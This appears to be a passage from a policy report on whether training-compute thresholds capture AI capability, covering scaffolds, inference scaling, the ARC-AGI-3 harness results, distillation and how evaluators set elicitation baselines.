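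Most of the estimated gains were above 5, and many were above 20. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the original training compute. For the model in the earlier example, trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, another 1% would bring the total to 9.09 × 10^24 FLOP, still under the European threshold.

LATS is the only agent scaffold in the table. It explores a tree of possible actions and uses test results and the model's own assessments to decide which branch to follow. On a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS did better than GPT-4 prompted with a few worked examples. GPT-4 probably took about ten times as much compute to train, though the compute figures for both models are outside estimates. On a question-answering test, Davidson and colleagues estimated that LATS improved performance as much as a roughly 400-fold increase in training compute would, but they had only two data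 points for the effect of training compute.

Several biases make the estimates too high. Researchers tend to test a new technique where it does well, and some of the larger models in the comparisons had used their training compute inefficiently, which made them easier to beat. Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains from step-by-step reasoning in newer models. Gains from these techniques are also often narrower than those from training. A calculator helps only with arithmetic, whereas a much larger training run tends to improve most abilities. Davidson and colleagues also suspected that gains shrink when techniques are combined, so two tenfold gains would make less than a hundredfold one.

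Even so, the safety margin that Heim and Koessler suggested may be too small. Setting the threshold one order of magnitude lower covers a compute-equivalent gain of up to 10, but many of the 2023 estimates exceed that on particular tasks.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, from August 2025, applies the measure to reasoning models. It estimates that GPT-4o would have needed about ten times as much pre-training compute to match o1 on three science and mathematics benchmarks. This gain comes from reasoning training and longer answers rather than from a scaffold, and the European total includes the compute used for that training. The 2026 studies of scaffolds discussed below report their results in points or shares of variation, which don't translate directly into FLOP.

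### Inference, systems and asset gains

Goemans and colleagues count fine-tuning for a narrow purpose, like scaffolds and tools, as a source of systems gain. Besides systems gain and inference gain, they describe asset gain, which comes from combining a model with something its developer and testers don't have, such as classified data, specialised hardware or government expertise.

Only the few holders of a restricted asset, mostly governments, can gain from it, while anyone who can pay for the compute can gain from more inference. Building a complicated scaffold takes expertise and compute for testing, but Goemans and colleagues argue that once people know the recipe, it "proliferates freely", unlike a proprietary model. The scaffold AutoGPT, for example, was the top trending project on the code-sharing site GitHub in April 2023. Running a copied scaffold can still be expensive, since LATS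 needs about 80 times as much inference compute per problem.

The size of asset gain is hard to estimate because few people can test it. Goemans and colleagues cite Davidson and colleagues for the claim that specialised data can be worth a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute. But the estimates that high came from fine-tuning on scientific papers and on human feedback, neither of which resembles a classified dataset. For the scientific papers, the lower bound from fine-tuning alone was a 67-fold increase on the hardest mathematics tests. A higher figure of 1,700-fold was extrapolated, and Davidson and colleagues thought some of their extrapolated figures implausibly high.

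Goemans and colleagues think most systems that companies build on frontier models don't extend what AI can do. One exception is Google's Big Sleep, which gave a model software tools such as a debugger and became the first agent of its kind to find a previously unknown security flaw. Another is the scaffold that a Chinese state-sponsored group built around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in autumn 2025.

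### The same model with two scaffolds

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games whose rules players have to discover without instructions. The score depends on how efficiently a model acts compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two scaffolds. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% with one scaffold and 99.9% with the other.

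With the Standard harness, the lower-scoring scaffold, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long records. The table shows the scores and total costs at different levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much reasoning the model does before it acts. Costs are rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

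| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

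The two harnesses' best scores come from different reasoning settings, but the gap between the harnesses is at least 35 points at every setting. More reasoning helped a great deal with the Standard harness but hardly at all with the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* noted that the model did better with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness.

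OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) identifies two memory failures in the official scaffold. The scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again from a list of its moves and some brief notes. The scaffold also deleted the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and compacted the record, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

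OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but ARC Prize's results for Astra show that the scaffold's effect is real. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so the better scaffold mostly restored their training conditions. But customers can use the same memory features, so the lower score isn't a safe estimate of Astra's abilities.

ARC Prize now reports results from both the Standard harness, which compares models from different developers on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter, which shows what each model can do with its developer's own features. Mixing the two is misleading. TNW admitted that its launch coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra's comparable score was 62.7%.

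### Improving a hacking agent for $36

Small compute budgets can also make a difference on hacking tasks. The Princeton-led study *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) allowed eight hours of computing on an Nvidia H100 chip, at a cost of less than $36. That chip performs roughly 10^15 operations per second at full speed, so the budget was at most about 3 × 10^19 FLOP, or three millionths of the European threshold.

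An agent built on an openly available model with 32 billion parameters attempted 36 capture-the-flag tasks from a competition for high-school students. With one attempt of up to 20 rounds, it solved 58% of the tasks on average. The best strategy within the budget raised its success rate by more than 40%, to above 81%.

Much of that gain may come from repeated sampling, because the baseline allowed one attempt and the best strategy allowed several. But Wei and colleagues also compared strategies at equal compute, which allowed either up to 33 ordinary attempts per task or up to 15 in which the model revised its instructions after each failure. The strategy with revision did better despite allowing fewer attempts, so the way the scaffold used past attempts also helped.

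An attacker who gets only one attempt can't use either strategy. The attacker can still improve the agent beforehand, but this uses more of the 8-hour budget. Fine-tuning the agent on 33 of its own successful runs, for example, took about 7 hours, including the final test. The study shows how little compute it takes to raise a small model's score, but not that the model became dangerous, because the test tasks were for high-school students.

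### Separating a scaffold's effect from its extra tokens

A scaffold often makes a model use more tokens, and the extra tokens alone can raise its score. Suppose a scaffold raises a model's score from 40% to 60% but uses eight times as many tokens as one ordinary attempt. If eight ordinary attempts with the same verifier would reach 55%, the scaffold's design accounts for only 5 of the 20 points.

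Davidson and colleagues' estimate for LATS doesn't separate the scaffold's effect from the effect of extra inference compute. They list the extra compute next to the compute-equivalent gain, but they don't work out how much of the gain GPT-3.5 would have got from using 80 times as much compute on ordinary attempts. Wei and colleagues' comparison at equal compute does separate the two effects, although their headline figure of 40% doesn't.

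Extra tokens can't explain the ARC-AGI-3 results, because the models used fewer tokens with the better scaffolds. A model that retains what it has worked out doesn't have to work it out again. On the 167 combinations of game and reasoning level that Astra solved with both scaffolds, ARC Prize found that it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter. The full runs with that scaffold also cost less at every reasoning level. In OpenAI's experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol used about a sixth as many output tokens with the better scaffold.

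### How scaffolds compare with models

Across a wide range of models, the choice of model usually matters more than the choice of scaffold. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) estimated both effects across a collection of benchmarks. The strongest and weakest models differed by 0.451 in raw score and the best and worst scaffolds by 0.087, so the range for models was 5.2 times as large. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites a similar result from the Agents' Last Exam benchmark, where scores spanned 4.9 points across five scaffolds with the same model and 16.8 points across twelve models with the same scaffold.

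*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) found that, on 100 software engineering tasks, the variance in scores between scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance between models. Changing the scaffold reversed the order of two models in six of nine comparisons. But the three models were close in ability, never more than 5 points apart with the same scaffold, and the ratio depends on how much the chosen models and scaffolds differ. A scaffold is unlikely to make a very weak model match a very strong one, but it can determine which of two similar models does better.

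The effect of a scaffold also varies between models. *Harness-Bench* (2026) tested ten models with seven scaffolds on 274 tasks. On one measure of success, better models' results varied less between scaffolds (a correlation of −0.73), but there was little sign of this in the share of tasks completed perfectly (+0.16). For medical tasks, *MedicalHarness* (2026) gives a useful way to separate how well particular models and scaffolds suit each other from their average effects and from the variation between repeated runs. If the match between model and scaffold matters a lot, a regulator can't correct for scaffolds by adding the same number of points to every model's score.

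### Whether the base model is still the limit

Goemans and colleagues consider the objection that scaffolds don't change the risk much because the underlying model still limits what a scaffolded system can do. Big Sleep and other well-known systems used models at or near the frontier, so oversight of frontier models would cover them. Weaker models may also gain less from scaffolds. Davidson and colleagues report that step-by-step reasoning helped larger models more, and that small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools.

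Newer models also learn to work without older scaffolds. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) proposes that training on coding tasks now teaches models to search for the next step, recover from failures and judge when to stop, all of which once required special software. In its machine-learning engineering tests, a stronger model with a basic scaffold tended to catch up with a weaker model that had a specialised one. *DCAS* (2026) reports that a model trained on 576 successful runs from a scaffold with a planning step also did better with other scaffolds. Ho and Denain, in an August 2025 newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, expected that models trained to work together would replace groups of models that rely on elaborate prompts.

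Training a model to do without its scaffold isn't always easy. In the experiments in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), models trained to imitate a scaffolded model of the same size did worse than the scaffolded model, though larger models, longer reasoning and simpler scaffolds narrowed or closed the gap. The paper also proves, under an assumption from complexity theory, that a model that writes only a short chain of reasoning can't carry out some searches that a scaffold can. If a developer has to train a larger model to match a smaller one with a scaffold, the extra training compute counts towards a threshold. But no amount of training lets a model recall text that its scaffold has deleted. Astra was one of the newest models in September 2026, and its best score still rose by 37 points when its scaffold preserved more of its work.

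Goemans and colleagues reply that even if frontier models set the upper limit, scaffolds raise the capability that is widely accessible, so more people can achieve dangerous results. This matters for compute thresholds because a model doesn't have to be the best in the world to do serious harm. An older model below the threshold might become dangerous with a scaffold that someone else designed and published. This is plausible, but the evidence here doesn't establish it. Wei and colleagues' small model improved on school-level tasks, and Big Sleep used a much stronger model. None of these experiments compared a well-scaffolded model below a legal threshold with one above it on dangerous tasks.

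## How much training compute can be replaced by inference compute

Several researchers have estimated how much extra inference compute a model needs to match one trained with more compute. Their estimates come from games and ordinary benchmarks rather than dangerous tasks.

### Ord's argument and its limit

In February 2025, Ord argued that a model below a threshold might reach the level of one above it. He drew on earlier studies in which ten times as much inference compute often helped as much as 3 to 10 times as much pre-training compute, and suggested a rule of thumb:

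effective orders of magnitude = orders of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of inference

This rule roughly reproduces his example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP. Using ten thousand times the usual inference compute is an increase of four orders of magnitude, and 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so the model would perform almost like one trained with 10^27 FLOP. A model trained with a tenth of the European threshold would then perform almost like one trained with a hundred times the threshold.

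Few users could pay 10,000 times the usual price for every query. Ord expected the threat to come at first from someone who paid that much for only a few important tasks, and who might be able to afford even 100,000 times the usual price for them.

The rule has no upper limit, but in practice the gains from more inference compute plateau. Ord thought that a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the usual compute might waste most of it, and that getting past a plateau takes substantial research. As a sign of progress, he cited a chart showing that OpenAI's o3 made use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. But these are different models, so some of the difference in their scores may come from training.

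In February 2025, Ord wrote that more inference at deployment would "derail the current paradigm of AI governance via training compute thresholds". In October, the Centre for the Governance of AI published a more cautious version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), in which he wrote that it would "potentially undermine" measures that rely on such thresholds. He also changed a heading about "breaking" the strategy to one about complicating it, but kept the example of 10^24 and 10^27.

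The October version adds that regulators need not abandon compute thresholds, because models with a lot of training compute also benefit from more inference and will probably still include the most capable ones. This is a good reason to rank models by compute, but a weaker reason to keep any particular threshold. If every model improves by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, yet a model at 10^24 FLOP may now be able to do something dangerous. Ord similarly argues that a thief who wants help with a few tasks, such as obtaining information about biological weapons, could get it by stealing any of a larger number of models.

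### Curves of equal capability

On a chart with training compute on the horizontal axis and inference compute per task on the vertical axis, an equal-capability curve joins all the combinations that give the same score. The curve is roughly L-shaped. Where it slopes down, a developer can make up for less training compute with more inference. Where it is vertical, the model has reached its plateau, and no amount of inference can make up for less training. Where it is horizontal, more training no longer reduces the inference the model needs.

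The slope gives the exchange rate. Suppose that, on the sloping part, ten times as much training compute adds 14 points to a score and ten times as much inference adds 10. A model with a tenth of the training compute is then 14 points behind, and needs 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference to catch up. In general:

inference factor = (training factor)^r

where r is the number of orders of inference that replace one order of training. The formula applies only on the sloping part of the curve.

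In *Trading off compute in training and inference*, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) fitted curves of this kind to data on four techniques. They counted a trade as useful only where the curve's exchange rate was better than 6 to 1. The table gives their general expectations, relative to models such as GPT-4.

| Kind of task | Reduction in training compute | Increase in inference compute |
|---|---|---|
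| Most language tasks | About 10× | 10–100× |
| Step-by-step reasoning, or tasks that divide into easier parts | About 100× | 100–1,000× |
| Tasks with cheap checking and many parallel attempts | 1,000–10,000× | 100,000–1,000,000× |

The "most language tasks" in the table exclude tasks that need specific facts or very particular skills. This exclusion may matter for biology, because a model can't always work out a fact it never learned.

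Easy checking mainly extends the range over which extra inference compute can replace training compute, without much reducing the amount needed. In coding competitions where the user could submit only ten programs, Villalobos and Atkinson found that about 1.45 orders of magnitude more inference compute replaced one order of magnitude of training compute, and then the gains stopped. With unlimited submissions, the replacement took about 1.5 to 2 orders of magnitude, but the gains continued over a much larger range. They expected few economically important tasks to be this easy to check, but named hacking as a possible one.

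They had low confidence in the largest trades. They had extended the coding curve to twice the range of their data, and on an easier mathematics test the gains from extra attempts eventually stopped. They thought combining techniques might save two or three orders of magnitude of training compute, but did not expect similar techniques ever to save more than three or four. Ord's example saves three, which is close to that limit.

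The amount of inference compute needed to replace training compute can also change as a model improves. Villalobos and Atkinson found that weak programs for the board game Hex needed about 1.6 orders of magnitude more search to replace one order of magnitude of training. Stronger programs could replace 1.6 orders of training with only 1.1 orders of search. Near perfect play, neither could replace the other.

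Two mathematical studies suggest why no single exchange rate between training and inference compute fits every case. In a simplified model of learning, *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) finds that more training makes each extra attempt more useful, up to a point, so a developer with a fixed budget should put more into training than a constant rate would suggest. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) finds that extra inference does better than extra training when the task is fairly easy and the system that scores the answers is good, but that this advantage shrinks on harder tasks. If dangerous tasks are hard for a small model, both results imply that extra inference is a poor substitute for training on those tasks.

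### Spending more on training to save inference

Companies often do the opposite and use more training compute to reduce inference compute. They can get the same performance from a model with fewer parameters by training it on more data than would minimise training compute, which is called overtraining. Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that this can reduce inference compute by about 0.7 orders of magnitude if training compute increases by 1.2 orders.

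Two equally capable models can differ by a factor of 16 in training compute because one developer wanted its model to use less compute at inference. This difference is larger than the gap between the European and Californian thresholds.

Overtraining can also help users who make many attempts. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) looks for the best combination of model size, training data and number of attempts within a total compute budget, and consistently recommends small, overtrained models. Each attempt with a smaller model takes less compute, so the same budget allows more attempts. Two models with the same training compute can therefore differ in how much a user can get from a fixed inference budget, even though both fall on the same side of any training compute threshold.

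### An estimate from newer models

In August 2026, Ruiloba Portilla estimated the exchange rate between training and inference compute from public results on four benchmarks: GPQA Diamond (science questions), AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam and a test of reasoning over long texts. The test results and token counts came from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, and the training compute estimates came from Epoch AI.

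Ruiloba Portilla divided the results into groups by training compute, each covering half an order of magnitude, and then into eight groups by the number of tokens used. The averages of the ten best scores in each group show how performance changes with tokens at a given level of training compute. At every token budget, models with more training compute scored higher.

To estimate an exchange rate between training and inference compute, Ruiloba Portilla compared how many tokens different groups of models needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond. Models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, and models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300. The post gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of 25, but these figures differ by a factor of about 14, or 1.2 orders of magnitude.

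The estimate is uncertain for other reasons too. Each group covers half an order of magnitude of training compute, so models in groups nominally one order of magnitude apart could differ by anything from half an order to one and a half. Most training compute figures for closed models are estimates. The groups also contain different models, so better training methods in one group could be mistaken for an effect of compute.

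The post also counts tokens rather than FLOP. A smaller model uses less compute per token, so generating 25 times as many tokens with it takes less than 25 times the compute. If developers increase parameters and training data in equal proportion, a model with ten times the training compute has about three times as many parameters, and 25 times the tokens from the smaller model takes only about eight times the compute. Some pairs of models are closer in parameter count. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took nine times as much compute to train as gpt-oss-20b but has only 1.4 times as many active parameters. For that pair, 25 times the tokens would take about 18 times the compute.

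Ruiloba Portilla also compared how much these two models gained from a higher reasoning setting. The larger model did better on every benchmark. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model's score rose about five times as steeply with extra tokens as the smaller model's, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench. The larger model tended to gain more on harder benchmarks, so giving both models extra inference would widen the gap on those benchmarks. However, this comparison uses only one pair of models and two reasoning settings.

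Ruiloba Portilla concludes that the data weakens Ord's argument. Their exchange rates match. If 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference compute replace one order of training compute, then one order of inference replaces about 0.7 orders of training, which is Ord's rule of thumb. They disagree about how much training compute inference can replace in total. Scores on these benchmarks levelled off in every period, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might stop improving with more inference compute long before it matched one trained with 10^27.

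That conclusion may not hold for dangerous tasks. None of the four benchmarks tests a dangerous capability, and the data doesn't cover repeated sampling, the technique that could replace the most training compute in the 2023 estimates. On AISI's hacking tasks, all ten models in one comparison were still improving at 50 million tokens per attempt.

### What the trade would cost

The table shows how many times more tokens a model would need to replace different amounts of training compute if there were no plateau. The last column assumes a task on which the larger model uses 10,000 tokens.

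| Training compute replaced | Factor from the GPQA token counts | Factor at 1.4 orders per order | Tokens at 1.4 orders per order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 14 | 25 | 250,000 |
| 100× | 210 | 630 | 6.3 million |
| 1,000× | 3,000 | 16,000 | 160 million |

A model trained with slightly less compute than a threshold needs little extra inference to match one trained at the threshold. If replacing each order of magnitude of training compute takes 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute, the model from the earlier example, trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, would need only about 16% more tokens to match one trained with 10^25 FLOP. It would need about 29 times as many tokens to match a model at California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

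Using even 160 million tokens on a single task is feasible. A model with 3 × 10^10 active parameters would use about 10^19 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the compute in a 10^24 FLOP training run. Some evaluators already allow more than 160 million tokens. The plateau therefore limits one determined user more than compute does.

Now suppose a company that serves many customers trains a model with 10^24 FLOP instead of 10^25 and then uses 25 times as many tokens to answer each query. It saves 9 × 10^24 FLOP on training. If the larger model would have had 10^11 parameters and used 1,000 tokens per query, the smaller one, with about 3 × 10^10 parameters, uses roughly 1.4 × 10^15 FLOP more on each query. This extra compute cancels the training saving after about 6.5 billion queries. At 300 million queries a day, a figure that Villalobos and Atkinson use as an illustration, that would take about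 three weeks. Avoiding a threshold this way therefore requires much less extra inference compute for someone with a few difficult tasks than for a company with a popular product.

### Smaller training runs that produced better models

OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). GPT-5 still did better on many useful tasks, including coding and search.

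Epoch AI attributes this to post-training. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New methods for training reasoning models then let developers get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that had needed to spend $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now spend $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training. The tenfold figure is a rough estimate from limited data and varies between benchmarks.

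OpenAI could have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks this would have taken too much time and too many experiments while competitors were catching up. The comparison covers only the final training runs. OpenAI's total spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall.

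This is evidence that training compute can rank two models in the wrong order, but not that a dangerous model fell below a legal threshold, since Epoch AI doesn't place GPT-5 below one.

It also doesn't show how much of GPT-5's advantage came from inference. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord tried to separate the gains from reinforcement learning and from longer answers in another reasoning model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. He compared it with an earlier model that he assumed was its starting point. He attributed any improvement at the same number of tokens to reinforcement learning, and the rest to longer answers.

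On a set of hard mathematics problems, the score rose by 34 points, 6 from training and 28 (82%) from answers up to 30 times as long. Longer answers accounted for 63% of the gain on GPQA Diamond and 92% on a set of competition problems. The two effects aren't really separate, because the training also taught the model to make good use of longer answers. The training compute counts towards a threshold, but most of the improvement appears only when a user pays for the extra tokens.

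Other cases are less well documented. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You of Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI itself considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. A forum post, *How to update if pre-training is dead*, estimates that DeepSeek pre-trained its reasoning model R1-0528 with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is under a third of the European threshold and 0.5% to 1% of the post's estimate for GPT-4.5.

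Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* predicts that any capability that appears at the frontier will be widely available within a year, partly because open models that can run on a personal computer are not far behind. Better training methods could also explain why these models catch up, so their progress doesn't show how far inference compute can substitute for training compute.

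The drop in training compute from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 may also be temporary. Epoch AI noted that companies were increasing post-training compute so quickly that it would soon be a large part of total training compute. Its best guess in September 2025 was that OpenAI's next flagship model would use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

### Other ways to stay below a threshold

In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos describe four ways for a developer to get more capability while staying below a threshold: using more inference, fine-tuning a model, reusing an existing model to train another, and expanding a small model into a larger one.

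Extensive fine-tuning works like further pre-training. Pistillo and Villalobos calculate that about 15% more training compute lowers a model's loss by 2%, which they treat as the smallest clear improvement. Fine-tuning could have been a loophole under the 2023 US executive order, which didn't make clear whether it counted toward the compute threshold, but the EU includes it in its total.

A developer can expand a trained model by adding parameters and continuing to train it. The expanded model reaches a given level of performance with 20–76% less compute than a model of the same size trained from scratch. Even the largest saving is only about a factor of four. The saving is smaller if the developer must also count the compute used to train the original model, as it probably would have to in Europe.

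Reusing a model could save more compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distilling a teacher model into a student, and similar methods, can save up to a factor of ten. That seems optimistic for distilled language models. In several of their examples, the student was much smaller than the teacher but wasn't shown to be equally capable. In the experiment they plot, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a factor of 2.5. Their other tenfold savings come from reinforcement-learning agents.

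Their estimates for inference come from the 2023 study, which Villalobos co-wrote, so they aren't independent support for it. They also miscount in an example where a developer raises inference compute per request from 10^11 to 10^15 FLOP. They call this three orders of magnitude, when it is four, and equate it to two orders of magnitude of training compute. By either count, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would perform like one above the European threshold.

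### Inference that produces training data

A developer can also use extra inference to train a better model of about the same size. Ord describes a process called iterated distillation and amplification. The developer first amplifies a model by giving it much more inference compute, then trains a new model to produce equally good answers without the extra compute. The developer can repeat these steps with each new model for as long as it helps.

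Training a network on the results of its own search worked for Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero used a neural network to suggest moves, and a search that called the network thousands of times to choose better ones. DeepMind trained the network to predict the search's choices, then ran the search again with the improved network. After 40 days, the program with search had a rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. The final network had learned part of what originally took a lot of inference, and without any search it was rated 3,055, about the level of a human professional.

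It is less clear that the process would work for language models, because many questions have no automatic check like the rules that settle who won a game of Go. Ord warned that the improvement might stop quickly, or that each new model might need many more parameters. In October 2025, he added that no laboratory was known to have used the full process successfully on language models, which he took as a reason for doubt. A single round is more plausible, and he cites reports that OpenAI may have used o1 to generate training data for o3.

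Ruiloba Portilla considers this route a bigger challenge to thresholds than extra inference after release, but has only indirect evidence. Models have shrunk by about half every 15 months, relative to the size that would minimise training compute, and running them has become much cheaper. Both trends make training data cheaper to generate. But companies also want small models because they are cheaper to serve to customers, so the trends don't show that anyone is repeating the process. There may also be a limit to how small a model can get. Ruiloba Portilla cites work by Huang and colleagues which found that models below a certain size can't learn rare, complex tasks, however much data they see.

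Not every developer uses AI-generated data in pre-training. Microsoft AI (2026) pre-trained its MAI-Thinking-1 model on 30 trillion tokens of human-generated material and tried to remove any text written by AI, though this doesn't rule out generated data at later stages.

The European rule counts the compute used to generate non-public training data towards the student model's total, but not the compute used to train the teacher model. Generating the data can add little. A teacher with 10^11 active parameters uses about 2 × 10^23 FLOP to generate a trillion tokens, which would raise a student's total from 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, still far below the European threshold. It can add a great deal in reinforcement learning, where much of the compute goes into generating attempts. According to Ord, xAI used roughly 10^26 FLOP for post-training on Grok 4, apparently without much improvement.

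The teacher may also escape scrutiny if its developer never releases it. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a company that keeps an "incognito" teacher above the threshold in-house and sells a student below it. They propose applying the rules to the student whenever its teacher is above the threshold. Epoch AI also asks whether a student's compute total should include the compute used to train its teacher.

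When a process has many rounds, the European count depends on whether the developer keeps training one model or starts a new one each round. Suppose each round takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, including the compute used to generate data. If the developer keeps training the same model, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo Zero, the total passes the 10^25 threshold in the ninth round. If it trains a new model from scratch each round, each model's total is 1.2 × 10^24, so none reaches the threshold.

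## How elicitation baselines are set and compared

Any claim that one model is more dangerous than another, or that inference can replace some training, relies on comparing test scores. If evaluators used different elicitation baselines for the models, part of the difference in scores may come from the baselines.

### What a baseline fixes

A full baseline includes more than the budget, scaffold, attempts and feedback. The table lists its main parts, with an example of how two evaluators might differ on each.

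| Part of the baseline | How two evaluators might differ |
|---|---|
| Token budget | One counts every token the model reads or writes, the other only what it writes |
| Attempts | One reports the average of ten attempts, the other counts a task as solved if any of the ten succeeds |
| Scaffold | One keeps the model's reasoning between steps, the other deletes it |
| Tools | One gives the model a command line, the other only a text box |
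| Feedback | One says whether an answer is right and allows another try, the other accepts the first answer |
| Fine-tuning | One first trains the model on similar tasks, the other tests it as released |
| Safeguards | One tests a version that refuses dangerous requests, the other a "helpful-only" version that rarely refuses |
| Scoring rule | One gives partial credit, the other requires a complete solution |

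Smaller choices matter too. McFadyen and colleagues counted the tested model's input, output and reasoning tokens, but not the grading model's tokens. They also capped the tested model's reasoning at 16,000 tokens per call from the scaffold. Because they used larger budgets than usual and at most 100 tasks per benchmark, they warn against comparing their scores on the non-hacking benchmarks directly with published ones.

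Other evaluators limit output tokens, turns or hours, and converting one limit into another requires data from actual runs. Two evaluators could also report the same limit of 1 million tokens but count tokens differently. If only one counts tokens the model re-reads, the other could let the model work about 75 times as long, based on the earlier example of a run with compaction.

### Ways to match two models

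Suppose evaluators test two models, A and B, on the same hacking tasks. The models and their scores are invented.

| Token budget per attempt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 30% | 25% |
| 50 million | 35% | 60% |

A is ahead at 2 million tokens, and B is far ahead at 50 million. If both scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of the token budget, B overtakes A at about 3.4 million tokens. If a company set a capability threshold of 50% on this test, B would reach it at about 20 million tokens.

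Giving both models the same number of tokens is simple and doesn't require knowing how either model works. But a larger model uses more compute per token, and developers divide text into tokens in different ways, so two models given equal tokens can use very different amounts of compute.

An evaluator could instead spend the same amount of money on each model. If A costs $0.20 per million tokens and B costs $2, ten dollars buys 50 million tokens from A or 5 million from B, and both score about 35%. If the trends continue, A scores higher on smaller budgets and B on larger ones. Matching by cost helps judge what a paying customer could do. But prices include the seller's profit and can fall suddenly without any change to the model. Someone running stolen weights also pays for chips rather than tokens.

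Matching by time suits tasks with a deadline, such as breaking into a system before its owner fixes a flaw. But it doesn't show how much compute the model used, because ten copies running side by side take no longer than one. A model may also do badly only because its provider's servers are slow.

Finally, an evaluator can compare each model's best score, however much inference it took. This comes closest to measuring whether a model can do something dangerous at all, but it doesn't show how much effort the evaluators put into each model or how many tokens each model used. Goemans and colleagues cite a case in which DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several well-known benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

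McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations of models at equal budgets, over a wide range of budgets. The high end shows what a well-funded group could achieve, and the low end shows what almost anyone could. For A and B, this means publishing both curves, which would show that they cross. This can't be seen from either row of the table alone.

### Noam Brown's case for curves

Noam Brown, who worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, made a similar case in talks at two machine-learning conferences in 2026. (He is not the Brown of *Large Language Monkeys*.) In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, he argues that a single benchmark number hides trends in both capability and safety. The problem grows as longer reasoning, scaffolds and groups of agents let models benefit from more inference. He proposes evaluating models by plotting performance against compute, and updating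 benchmarks and companies' preparedness frameworks to account for realistic high-compute use.

His proposal for frameworks matters more for thresholds than his proposal for benchmarks, because a company that checks a capability threshold at only one budget may release a model without the safeguards it needs, while a customer who sees only one benchmark score may choose the wrong model. In the invented example, a company that tested B at 2 million tokens would record 25%, half its threshold score, and a customer with a larger budget could then get the same model to score above the threshold.

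Stating a budget in the framework would also help when a developer gives a released model a new mode that uses more inference on each answer. Outsiders may disagree about whether the mode needs its own safety report, because the model is the same but critics could argue that its abilities have changed. If the framework required tests up to, say, 50 million tokens per task, the earlier tests would cover a mode that used 5 million, but a mode that used 500 million would need new ones.

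A curve has to stop somewhere, however, and longer tests cost more. Evaluators still have to decide how much compute counts as realistic.

### What a given actor could elicit

Goemans and colleagues suggest deciding this by threat modelling, working out who might misuse a model and how. They consider the upper limit of a model's capability increasingly hard to find, because the search takes ever more inference and experiments with scaffolds. They say developers increasingly ask what an actor with given resources could elicit from the model in a given time.

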